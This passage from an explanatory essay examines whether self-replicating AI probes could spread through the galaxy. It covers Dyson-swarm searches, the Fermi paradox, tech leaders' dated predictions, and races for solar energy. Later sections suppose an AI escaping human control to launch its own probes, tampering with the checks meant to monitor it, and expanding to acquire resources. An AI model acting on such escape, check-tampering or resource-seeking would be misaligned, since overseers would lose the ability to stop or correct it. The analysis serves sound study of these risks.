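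With that many steps, humans look oddly early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. To explain this, Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilizations will soon occupy the available space, so any civilization that arises independently has to do so before then. They estimate how often expanding civilizations start by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time.

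Hanson and colleagues infer the speed from the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. Light from an expanding front reaches us before the front does, and the faster the front moves, the shorter the gap. Ignoring the expansion of space, we could watch a front that started a billion light-years away for 9 billion years before it arrived if it moved at 0.1c, for 1 billion years at 0.5c, and for only 110 million at 0.9c. In the model, expanding civilizations already hold a third to a half of all space by the time a typical new one starts. If they were slow, we would probably see enormous altered regions, many of which would look wider than the full Moon. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of c very unlikely and conclude that the fronts move at more than half the speed of light.

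"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that ours would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Without competitors, a civilization expanding from Earth at 0.5c could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies, so on these figures rivals would take at least about 99 percent of them.

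Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These look unlikely because each seems to have happened only once, but other origins may have died out without leaving a trace. Three known species of amoeba acquired their photosynthetic structures separately from plants, only about 100 million years ago. Mills and colleagues argue that we would almost certainly not know about them if they had lived and died out a billion years ago. The first organism to succeed may also have occupied the available habitats and kept later ones from getting started.

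Changes in the environment, such as rising oxygen, may explain why humans evolved so late. People need more than half of today's oxygen level, and the air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history had passed.

The alternative proposed by Mills and colleagues is plausible enough to make Hanson's meeting dates very uncertain, though they do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Without hard steps, the steep rise with time disappears, and humans may not be early at all. The missing machines would then be harder to explain, because intelligent life would be more likely on any planet like Earth, though such planets might still be rare. Kipping's calculation avoids this dispute because it uses a constant spawn rate and includes no model of how life evolves.

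### Looking for captured starlight

Machines that capture starlight must give off the energy as heat. A star surrounded by a swarm of them, called a Dyson swarm, would therefore look dim in visible light and bright in infrared, and so would a galaxy full of such stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) lists searches of other galaxies from 1999 to 2021, none of which found a strong candidate.

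In a survey published in 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues used WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope, to study about 100,000 galaxies. No one in any of them was converting more than 85 percent of the galaxy's starlight into infrared. The share could have been above half in 50 of them, but dust also converts starlight into infrared in galaxies that are forming many stars. The survey is good evidence that machines are not capturing almost all the starlight in nearby galaxies, but it is little evidence against machines using a tenth of it.

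A wave of expansion would fill a whole neighbourhood of galaxies and leave other neighbourhoods empty, so the survey's 100,000 galaxies are not 100,000 separate tests. In Kipping's late-start case, the average wave at 0.1c would have reached about 170,000 galaxies, so every galaxy in the survey could lie in the same gap between waves. We also see a galaxy 300 million light-years away as it was 300 million years ago, and machines could have filled it since.

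Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala in Sweden, looks for swarms around single stars in the Milky Way. Its first study, in 2022, examined more than 100 million stars. In the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a swarm, and the true figure may be zero. Suazo and colleagues then took about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. WISE had detected some 320,000 of these at longer wavelengths, and the team compared those with models of partial swarms. About 11,000 fitted. After the team removed young stars, dusty regions, weak signals and blurred images, seven candidates remained, all small red stars called M dwarfs.

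Most of the seven no longer look like good candidates. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied them along with three similar stars and found ordinary M dwarfs. The stars whose spectra they examined showed no sign of being young, as stars with dusty discs usually are. The extra infrared therefore had no obvious source near the stars.

The infrared light that seems to come from these stars may come from far behind them. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy in the background can look like heat from the star. Radio observations had already traced one candidate's infrared light to such a galaxy. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked older images of the other nine stars. They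 found strong evidence of a background object for two, weaker evidence for three and no obvious sign for four.

The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of those four in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away that produces the extra infrared. A swarm would have been at least 100 times closer to the star, too close for the telescope to separate the two. Only two of the ten stars now lack any sign of a background galaxy, and the Webb results show that finding no sign in older images is weak evidence that no galaxy is there.

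The original search underestimated how often a background galaxy appears close to a star by coincidence. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1 in 80,000. Suazo and colleagues applied that chance to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy added light. Applying the chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences, though other checks would have removed many of them. Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

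These results make it unlikely that machines have enclosed most of the stars around us. They are much weaker evidence against machines having reached every star and built only a small factory at each. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that such a quiet expansion is still possible and that people should look for its traces closer to Earth.

### Looking in the solar system

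Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have proposed searching images from lunar orbiters for alien objects. Ellery also favours searching the Moon, because it would be a good site for a probe's factory. A probe that built nuclear reactors from lunar material could have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the ground. Ellery suggests that the probe might also have buried an object there in exchange for the resources it used, perhaps a machine able to build anything.

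The isotope test gives scientists something definite to measure, but it would miss a probe that used solar power or never landed on the Moon. Ellery expects the traces of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from natural processes. These searches are only proposals so far. People have not searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a small machine that stopped working long ago, so Hart and Tipler's premise that nothing is here is less secure than it sounds.

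### Why an empty Earth is weak evidence

If machines had filled 99.9 percent of galaxies and nobody could evolve where they had arrived, every new civilization would appear in the remaining 0.1 percent. People would then find no machines on Earth, just as surely as they would in a universe without any. Because of this selection effect, our own location is not a fair sample of the universe.

How much the effect weakens Hart and Tipler's argument depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers dispute. Kipping considers two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist. Observers find their home free of machines whether their universe is nearly full or nearly empty, so finding ours free of them tells us very little about which universe we live in.

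The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies. Kipping assumes that waves start more often where civilizations are more common. If E is the expected number of waves to reach a galaxy (s × N in the earlier formula), the number of observers is then proportional to

E × exp(−E)

The first factor grows with the number of civilizations, and the second is the share of galaxies still empty. Their product is largest when E is 1 and machines have filled 63 percent of the universe. A universe 10 percent full would have about a quarter as many observers, and one 99.9 percent full would have about 2 percent as many. By this rule, our existence makes it more likely that waves are under way elsewhere, the reverse of what Hart and Tipler concluded.

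The result depends heavily on how civilizations and waves are linked. If waves are rare because civilizations seldom launch them, fewer waves would mean more empty galaxies without fewer civilizations, so the number of observers would be greatest with no waves at all. Kipping replies that the same rule would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which fits badly with the silence so far. Something has to keep the number of observers down, and waves would do that, but he accepts that there are other possible explanations.

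The absence of visibly altered galaxies is stronger evidence than the absence of alien machines on Earth. If expansion fronts moved at 0.1c and visibly changed the galaxies behind them, most civilizations would see some of those galaxies long before any machines arrived. We see none, which is evidence against slow, visible expansion even after allowing for the selection effect. Both absences are weak evidence against expansion near the speed of light, or by machines that barely change a galaxy's appearance.

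### Never tried or impossible

Even a perfect survey that found nothing would limit only a product of three numbers:

share of galaxies that start a lasting wave = civilizations per galaxy × chance that one launches × chance that the launch succeeds

Suppose the absence of visible expansion means that fewer than one galaxy in a million has produced a successful expansion. If every galaxy has produced one civilization and one in 1,000 of those has launched probes, then fewer than one launch in 1,000 can have succeeded. But if only one galaxy in several million has ever produced a civilization, all of those civilizations could have launched probes and succeeded. The sky would look equally empty in both cases, so its emptiness alone doesn't show whether spreading is nearly impossible or as easy as optimists think.

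Some people expect the middle number to be close to zero. Another reader of Centauri Dreams asks what return anyone would get from a one-way probe. Kipping cites Jason Wright's objection that such explanations require every civilization to make the same choice, when a single exception would be enough to produce visible expansion. This objection is strong if civilizations are common, but if there have only ever been a few, they might all have stayed home for their own reasons.

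*Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) gives a reason for the last number to be low. It argues that species face one threat after another, and that the number of survivors falls as a power of the number of threats, much as the number of scientists with n publications falls roughly as 1/n². Probes would face repeated threats too, so someone may have launched probes that didn't get far.

The point about accumulating dangers is sensible, but this law would not stop self-replicating machines. If the fraction of probes that survive falls as the inverse square of the number of generations, about one in 1,400 would remain after 37 doublings, and the fleet would still number 100 million. To stop the spread, losses in each generation have to outpace copying, and Peacock has no data on whether they would. The predatory probes that others have suggested may not stop the spread either. According to Kipping,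 simulations that Duncan Forgan published in 2019 found that predators generally made little difference to the number of probes.

We can't infer how fast an AI from Earth could spread from the absence of visible expansion by others. In Kipping's model, halving the speed of each expansion wave and multiplying the number of waves by eight leaves the same fraction of the universe filled, so we can't work out the speed without knowing how often waves start. Hanson's estimate of more than half the speed of light assumes that expanding civilizations exist and already hold a large part of the universe. If there are none, we would see an empty sky whether probes can reach 0.9c or only 0.01c.

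## Dated predictions that machines will fill the galaxy or universe

Several prominent people in technology have predicted when machines will spread through the galaxy or universe. News reports of these predictions often confuse the date when machines start to spread with the date when they finish. In 2016 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a widely used kind of neural network, told the WIRED2016 conference that trillions of self-copying robot factories would be working in the asteroid belt in 2050, and that AI would colonize the galaxy "a few million years later". Futurism's report, headlined *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, gave the start date as the finish date. Colonizing the galaxy by then would require machines to travel at more than 1,000 times the speed of light.

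### Dates for the start

To reach a trillion factories by Schmidhuber's 2050 date, one factory would have to double about 40 times. If it doubled once a year, which Davidson and Hadshar think possible on Earth with present technology, it would have had to start work in 2010, six years before he spoke. If it doubled every six months, the middle of Binder's range, it would have to start by 2030. Shipping a thousand factories from Earth instead of one would save ten doublings, or five years at that rate.

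A trillion factories of 100 tonnes each would use less than a ten-thousandth of the belt's material. But nobody has yet made even a bearing from asteroid ore, so meeting the date would require either a very early start or much faster growth than we would expect from existing industry. Missing it by a century would hardly affect the rest of the prediction, which is on a scale of a few million years.

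Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave an even earlier start date in a 2025 interview with WIRED. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as saying that if everything went well, we would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and that this "will begin to happen in 2030". The headline omits the word "begin". It is also unclear whether he expected star travel itself to begin that year, because the same sentence describes an "era of maximum human flourishing", of which star travel is only one part.

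If Hassabis meant the first launch to another star, his date of 2030 leaves almost no preparation time. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that he gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within five to ten years, so the AI that was supposed to make the journey possible might well not exist in 2030. If he meant early work on engines or cheaper rockets, the date is much easier to believe, but we can infer little from it about when a probe would leave. Even a probe that left in 2030 at 0.1c, with an engine that nobody has built, would not reach the nearest star until 2072.

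Kurzweil allowed more time, saying in 2002 that the spread beyond the solar system would begin within 200 years. By then, he said, machines would be using nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system. In 2005 he expected computing in the solar system to reach its limits before 2100. According to the economic models, industry would take from 15 to 1,240 years to use the Sun's whole output, so either date is possible if growth is fast.

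In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, estimated that space would become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that space-based data centres would then pay for self-growing bases on the Moon, a civilization on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the Universe". He has set no date for these later steps.

In October 2026 Musk went further and suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes his first use of the bootloader comparison, in 2014, when he hoped that people were more than "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then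 hands control to a larger one. Musk's opinion of the outcome has changed, though he still warns about the risks of AI. He has not forecast when machines would reach another star.

### Dates for a finished galaxy

Of the four, only Schmidhuber says how long the galaxy would take, and his estimate got shorter. Axios reported that in April 2017 he told the Guardian that AIs would have colonized the Milky Way "in a couple of million years". TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him at the AI for Good Global Summit in June as saying that AIs would start in this century, travel by radio and cover the galaxy "within a few hundred thousand years". He repeated the shorter estimate later that year in his Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*.

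If "a few" means three, crossing the galaxy's width of 100,000 light-years in these times would require the front of the expansion to move at 0.033c for the 2016 prediction, 0.05c for the April one and 0.33c for the June one. A front about a quarter slower would be enough, because the expansion would start from Earth rather than from one edge of the galaxy.

The first two speeds are close to those Hart and Tipler used to calculate times of 2 to 4 million years. A front moving at 0.033c takes 300 years to cover each 10-light-year hop. A probe at 0.1c spends 100 of those years in flight, which leaves 200 for building, twice what Tipler allowed but less than half of Freitas's 500 years. Freitas's slower factory would stretch the total to 6 million years, still roughly what Schmidhuber predicted. A few million years is therefore a reasonable estimate if the machines work, though the front would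 have to move almost 600 times as fast as Voyager 1.

A few hundred thousand years is much harder to achieve. The same 10-light-year hop would have to take 30 years. A probe at 0.5c would spend 20 of those in flight, leaving ten to land, build a factory and launch the next ships. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches would avoid the stops, but each ship would have to fly at a third of the speed of light and then brake. With the fusion engine they assume, a ship carrying a 500-tonne factory at that speed would weigh about 31,000 tonnes at launch. Accelerating it would take about 270 years of the world's present energy use, compared with 14 months for the 1,600-tonne ship that carries the same factory at 0.1c. A lighter factory would need proportionally less energy. Known physics permits all this, but it would require a far larger industry than today's or far smaller machinery.

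Radio does not remove the difficulty, because probes have to deliver the receivers first, which Schmidhuber concedes in the essay "will take considerable time". At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would take about a million years to deliver the farthest receiver. They would have to travel at about a third of the speed of light to meet his date.

Signals might help indirectly by making the probes lighter. A probe could travel without its AI, build a computer when it arrived and then receive the AI by radio. For a star 10 light-years away, a probe at 0.1c takes 100 years and a signal takes 10, so the senders could spend 90 years after launch improving the AI before they transmitted it. On Hein and Baxter's figures for the middle of this century, leaving out a computer with the power of a human brain would save dozens to hundreds of tons. But the probe would have to mine ore and make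 computer chips without human-level AI.

### The universe in 300 years

Kurzweil gave his figure of 300 years for the whole universe at a 2002 meeting held by the organizers of the Edge website (KurzweilAI, *Intelligence could saturate the universe, says Kurzweil*, 2002). He based the number on a trend in computing and did not calculate travel. In the reasoning Edge published, he assumed that the world's computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, or by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that all the matter in the universe amounts to about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so after 300 years the trend would carry computing past what the whole universe can hold.

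The time needed depends on the assumed growth rate. In Schmidhuber's essay, computers become ten times faster for the same money every five years. If total computing capacity grew at that rate, it would take 450 years to increase by a factor of 10⁹⁰.

A bigger problem is that computers are made of matter, so computing capacity can keep growing only if machines keep reaching more matter. Once they have used up the solar system, they have to expand outward to get more, and if they can't exceed the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only eightfold between the 100th and the 200th year of the expansion. On Kurzweil's trend, capacity would grow by a factor of 10³⁰ in the same century. The trend can continue only if machines can get around the speed of light, which is why he makes the 300 years conditional on that.

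Kurzweil acknowledges in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that intelligence will spread quickly or slowly depending on whether the speed of light is a fixed limit. He calls the idea of changing or circumventing that limit "highly speculative", but in his answer to Edge's question *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), he said that future technology would do one or the other. The questions and answers on the website for *The Singularity Is Near* give a time of "a couple of centuries" if wormholes are feasible. In a conversation with Tipler published by Terasem Journals, Kurzweil says the spread will take billions of years if light speed is a limit.

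If the speed of light is a limit, machines that left at that speed on the day Kurzweil spoke would be at most 300 light-years away after 300 years. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius holds about 260,000 star systems, or some 400,000 stars if the average system has one and a half. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, so the machines would have reached at most one in 250,000 of them, and no other large galaxy. If they took 200 years to set out, as Kurzweil allowed, they would have 100 years of flight and reach about 15,000 stars at light speed, or about ten star systems at 0.1c.

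To reach the most distant galaxies we can see in 300 years, machines would have to average about 150 million times the speed of light. One of Kurzweil's two reasons for thinking that something like this may be possible is that wormholes are consistent with general relativity. Tipler replied that the proposed shortcuts contradict the laws of physics as we now understand them. The equations do allow wormholes, but holding one open for a traveller would take a kind of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in the necessary amounts. Tipler's doubt therefore seems justified, though he has not proved that the shortcuts are impossible.

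Kurzweil's other reason is a disputed set of measurements suggesting that the speed of light has changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million over the past 2 billion years. An increase of that size would shorten light's 100,000-year trip across the galaxy by less than two days. Kurzweil argues that engineers are good at magnifying small effects, as they did with aircraft wings, which exploit a slight difference in air pressure. They would first have to confirm that this effect exists, then magnify it more than a million billion times.

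Schmidhuber accepts the light-speed limit and expects AIs to transform the rest of the reachable universe "within billions of years". Tens of billions would be closer, since even AIs spreading at the speed of light would reach only about an eighth of the reachable galaxies in 12 billion years. He also argues that the universe will last for many times its present age, which will probably leave enough time to reach all of it. If he means the whole universe, he overlooks its accelerating expansion, which has already put most galaxies permanently out of reach.

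### How much the statements count as evidence

The speeds in the table are averages over 100,000 light-years for the galaxy and 46 billion for the visible universe.

| Prediction | Start | Finish | Front speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2016 | factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 | galaxy, a few million years later | about 0.03c |
| Schmidhuber, April 2017 | no launch date | galaxy, a couple of million years | about 0.05c |
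| Schmidhuber, June 2017 | this century | galaxy, a few hundred thousand years | about 0.3c |
| Kurzweil, if light speed is a limit | within 200 years of 2002 | universe, billions of years | at most c |
| Kurzweil, if it is not | no separate date | universe, within 300 years of 2002 | about 150 million c |
| Hassabis, 2025 | 2030 | none | cannot be calculated |
| Musk, 2026 | none for the stars | none | cannot be calculated |

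Schmidhuber and Hassabis are experts on AI, so their views on whether machines will be able to do engineering carry weight. But crossing times depend on engines, dust and factories, on which they have no special expertise. Schmidhuber's essay is mostly about neural networks. It covers both the galaxy and the universe in one sentence and gives no probe speed or construction time. His figure for the galaxy also fell about tenfold between 2016 and June 2017, with no new engine or factory design to explain the change. His numbers are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. Their agreement with Hart and Tipler adds little support, because he may have been repeating the usual estimates.

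Axios reports that one scientist thought Schmidhuber was setting AI up to disappoint, like the Segway scooter, which its promoters had compared to the personal computer. AI has made enough progress since 2017 to answer much of that criticism, but most of that progress has been in software, so it is weaker evidence on whether machines can build starships out of asteroids.

Kurzweil's older forecasts were similarly mixed. In 2005 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10 quadrillion calculations a second around 2010, and one did in 2011. He also expected cheap table-top machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product from raw materials. Nothing close to that exists in 2026. A self-copying probe needs this kind of compact, general-purpose manufacturing, so his success with computers is a poor reason to trust his dates for space.

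Musk's commercial interest is another reason for caution. He sells rocket launches, and his February statement argued for putting data centres in orbit. He therefore had a reason to present the later steps as following naturally from the first, though that doesn't make him wrong.

The statements are more useful as evidence of what people want. One explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations is that those capable of launching self-copying probes choose not to. On Earth, the owner of a large rocket company has described spreading superintelligence as a possible success, and the head of a leading AI laboratory has spoken of colonizing the galaxy as something to look forward to. If machines never leave Earth, it is unlikely to be because too few people wanted them to.

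## Whether long travel times make a machine takeover of the universe remote

Even near the speed of light, crossing the galaxy takes about 100,000 years, some 20 times as long as people have had writing. Nobody alive today will see machines fill the galaxy, so a machine takeover of the universe seems to be no concern for now.

The early stages would be slow too. After 1,000 years, a front moving at 0.1c would have travelled 100 light-years and reached about 10,000 star systems, a ten-millionth of the galaxy. People would have centuries to notice and respond. Nobody can plan sensibly for the year 100,000, and dangers that AI might pose within a lifetime deserve more attention.

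This argument is based on when probes arrive, but it should be based on when they leave. Once self-copying probes are on their way, the outcome depends mostly on who launched them and what instructions they carry, which could become clear within decades of human-level AI. In the fastest economic forecasts, industry would be using the Sun's whole output 15 to 29 years after human-level AI, though in the slowest this could take more than 1,000 years. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev guesses that people are 50 to 200 years from having self-extending industry in space that can send probes to other stars.

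Slow flights do leave time for second thoughts. An order to stop travels at the speed of light, so it reaches a probe before the probe reaches its target if somebody sends it within

time to change course = L × (1/v − 1)

years of the launch, where L is the distance in light-years and v the probe's speed as a fraction of c. For the nearest star, that is 38 years at 0.1c, about four years at 0.5c and 15 days at 0.99c. But the order works only if the probe obeys it. If an AI had escaped human control and launched its own probes, people would have to chase them with faster machines and catch every one, because a single survivor could start the spread again.

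### The race for the Sun's energy

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that whoever expands into space first could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. Their precedent is Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and which remains powerful largely because of that land. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that captured even a small part of the rest could dwarf everyone else's industry without attacking anybody.

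A group with a Dyson swarm could also launch the most probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output would accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 0.99c, one for each galaxy they consider reachable. A group that rushed a single probe to Alpha Centauri while its rival built a Dyson swarm would probably lose, because the rival could soon send far more probes at higher speeds and might block any laser the first probe relied on.

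If two groups' industries grow at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

A five-year lead makes the leader 32 times as large as its rival if both double in size every year, and 1,024 times as large if both double every six months. Once the leader's swarm has taken most of the sunlight, the rival has little left to power its growth.

The same arithmetic gives rivals a strong reason to prevent such a lead. If industry doubled every year, a group that waited one year would miss as much growth as an economy growing 3 percent a year achieves in 23 years. Everyone with the technology would hurry to start, and they might start almost together.

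The contest might also end on Earth. Factories that can copy themselves in space could presumably do so more easily here, where industry still has room to double about nine times. A group with a large lead could overpower its rivals during that growth, before anyone had built much in orbit. A superintelligence might do so through better strategy, even if it had no more factories than its opponents.

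These are good reasons to doubt that one group will win by getting into space first, but they don't make the issue less urgent. If rivals start together, several of them will be able to launch probes, and they will have to agree on any rules early. If one group or one AI wins on Earth, it will control launches from the start.

### Shutting out rivals

A leader could try to stop everyone else from leaving the planet. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether debris in low orbits could do this. An outbound rocket spends only about eight minutes among the debris, so roughly one launch in 2 million would currently end in a fatal collision. Satellites could start a chain reaction in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions, but even then, on pessimistic assumptions, about 78 percent of launches would get through. Around a million tons of debris in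 the most dangerous sizes and orbits would stop unshielded rockets, but all the objects now in orbit together weigh less than 15,000 tons.

Somebody who released debris on purpose could do more damage, because a rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially as the amount of debris grows. In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a summary of the study, Moorhouse explains that if rockets hit seven fragments on average, a rival would need about 1,000 launches to have a better than even chance of getting one through. At 15 fragments, it would need more than 2 million. But rockets could carry shields, and other countries would probably notice anyone launching that much debris. Moorhouse now considers the danger much smaller than he expected. One reader suggests that lasers and interceptors in orbit would work better than debris at blocking launches, since a small hit can destroy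 a large rocket. A rival might still break through by launching its whole fleet at once from one place.

The first arrivals at another star might be able to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that owners might trade some systems or give them away, but that the final division would still depend heavily on the first. Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade for resources, because the defenders could destroy the resources before the invaders took them.

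Distance helps the defender because an attacker 100 light-years away sees the defences as they were a century ago. But a fast attack would give little warning. Light from the launch of a 0.99c weapon from that distance would reach the defender only about a year before the weapon did. A finished swarm of collectors might survive the hit, but a newly landed factory probably wouldn't. The first group to reach a star would therefore need enough of a lead to build defences there, and a few weeks might not be enough.

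### Faster probes overtake earlier ones

The first group to launch may not even be the first to arrive. If one probe leaves at speed v₁ and a faster one follows d years later at speed v₂, the second passes the first at a distance of

d × v₁ × v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

light-years. Suppose a 0.5c probe leaves 100 years before a 0.99c probe. The early probe is 50 light-years out when the later one starts, and the gap closes by 0.49 light-years every year. The faster probe goes past after 102 years of flight, about 101 light-years from Earth. If the early probe travels at 0.99c and the later one at 0.999c, the gap starts at 99 light-years and closes by only 0.009 light-years a year. The overtaking then happens about 11,000 light-years out.

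The table assumes that each group sends a probe directly to every star it wants and keeps whatever it reaches first.

| First group's speed | Speed of a group leaving 100 years later | Overtaking distance | What the first group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 12.5 light-years | about 20 star systems |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 101 light-years | about 10,000 star systems |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | about 11,000 light-years | about 5 percent of the galaxy's disc |
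| 0.99c | 0.99c | never | every star it aims at |

So a head start lasts only against probes that are no faster, and even then the first group can lose it by pausing. If that group travelled at 0.1c in 10-light-year hops and stopped for 500 years at each star, a rival that left a century later and flew directly to its targets at the same speed would arrive first everywhere beyond the first stop.

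Close to the speed of light, however, there is little speed left to gain. Even a flash of light sent 100 years after a 0.99c probe would need to travel 9,900 light-years to catch it, and with a head start of just over 1,000 years the probe would reach any star in the galaxy first. Reaching 0.999c also takes 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 0.99c. If the probe has to brake with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter engine, it must also carry much more fuel, which raises the total energy needed to about 27 times as much.

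The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* suggests that an early fleet could stay ahead by improving its probes during the flight. The probes would gather material on the way, carry out research and speed up from 0.99c to 0.999c. A reader objects that accelerating the gathered material to a probe's own speed would take a huge amount of energy, and that a 0.999c probe that made detours for supplies could lose to a 0.99c probe flying straight. Both objections seem right, so improving probes in flight is a poor way to stay ahead.

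Engineers planning the first interstellar missions have a version of the same problem. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes it as a postulate that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the target sooner and with better equipment. This eventually stops being true. Andrew Kennedy showed in 2006 that if speeds grow exponentially, some launch date minimizes the total of waiting and travel time, as *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) recounts. If speeds grow at a rate g per year, the best time to leave is when the trip would take 1/g years. At 1 percent a year, that is when the trip would take 100 years, because from then on a year of waiting saves less than a year of flight. Speeds also can't grow past the speed of light, so a group that can already reach 0.5c can never cut its travel time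 by more than half.

Waiting for faster probes is more worthwhile over longer distances, because a tiny gain in speed then makes up for a long delay. Sandberg therefore thinks that rational rivals might wait until their technology has stopped improving. Industrial power would then matter more than launching first, because the group with the most resources would win by sending the same probes to the same places slightly faster. A weaker group would do better to leave early in secret, or to put all its energy into a few fast probes and hide their targets.

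### Whether one AI could hold the galaxy

Controlling the settled stars would be harder than reaching them. A message across the galaxy and its reply would take about 200,000 years. Even between stars 10 light-years apart, an exchange would take 20 years, and an AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would do 20,000 years' worth of human thinking in that time.

Machines in different systems would therefore tend to grow apart. Each would learn from different surroundings, improve itself in its own way and make decisions that the others heard about only much later. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce cooperation over such distances, so bad rules, or none, could lead to great waste once the colonies lose contact. If the machines did drift apart, the AI that launched them would lose control of them, leaving billions of machines acting independently.

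MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect less drift. Religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions exactly. A government run by AI could copy its officials as well as its laws. Error-correcting codes could prevent nearly all accidental changes, and direct launches would need only two or three generations of machines. The copied officials wouldn't have to consult one another about everything, because identical programs given the same information make the same decisions.

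Copies of an AI at different stars would not have identical information for long. Exact copying preserves a goal as written, but the machines would still have to apply it to situations their builders never imagined. They could disagree about what it requires, as judges who read the same constitution often do. Builders could forbid the machines to learn anything that might change their goals, but such machines might cope badly with unfamiliar star systems. Builders could instead keep an unchanging copy of the original AI at every star to check the working one, but this would help only as long as the working AI could not tamper with the check.

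Goals seem more likely to stay fixed when they are simple instructions, such as building ten probes and sending them on, than when they require judgement. But simple instructions are enough to fill a galaxy. The lack of central control would limit what the first AI could do with distant stars and make the expansion harder to call off.

### Whether an AI would expand at all

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and material, which gives most AIs some reason to expand. Ivliev adds motives that apply even to an AI with modest needs. It might want backups in case of disaster, archives of knowledge, a closer look at living planets, a store of biological material, spare computing or simply more options later. He considers backups rational whenever

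p × V > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the share of its energy that the backups cost. That share could be very small. Launching one of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes every year at 0.01c would take about one part in 14 million of the world's present energy use, ignoring losses, and over 10,000 years it would provide a probe for each star system within 100 light-years.

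The formula leaves out the chance that a backup fails and the harm a successful one might do. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) argues that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. If some weapon could destroy every settled system, and each of a billion independent systems had a one-in-a-million chance of building it, about 1,000 of them would. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, but a cautious AI might prefer to have only a few colonies that it could monitor.

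Backups also require only a few colonies, not a whole galaxy. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that if each of n independent attempts has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each colony has an even chance of surviving, ten colonies give a 99.9 percent chance that at least one does, and another 100 billion colonies add almost nothing to that chance.

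Vallstrom thinks the same is true of resources in general. Under his strict definition, returns diminish if benefits eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources used, as a logarithm does. Studies have found that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. If an AI's benefits rose with the logarithm of its resources, each tenfold increase would add the same benefit. Going from the world's present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 13 tenfold increases, and going from one star to 100 billion takes 11 more. The rest of the galaxy would therefore be worth less to such an AI than its first swarm.

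Even with diminishing returns, however, expansion could be worthwhile because it takes so few resources. On the same logarithmic scale, the gain from adding a second star like the Sun is nearly 700,000 times the loss from giving up a millionth of the first star's output. Diminishing returns would therefore stop an AI from expanding only if something else made distant stars hard to obtain or nearly worthless. An AI might also have a goal without diminishing returns, such as running as many calculations as possible.
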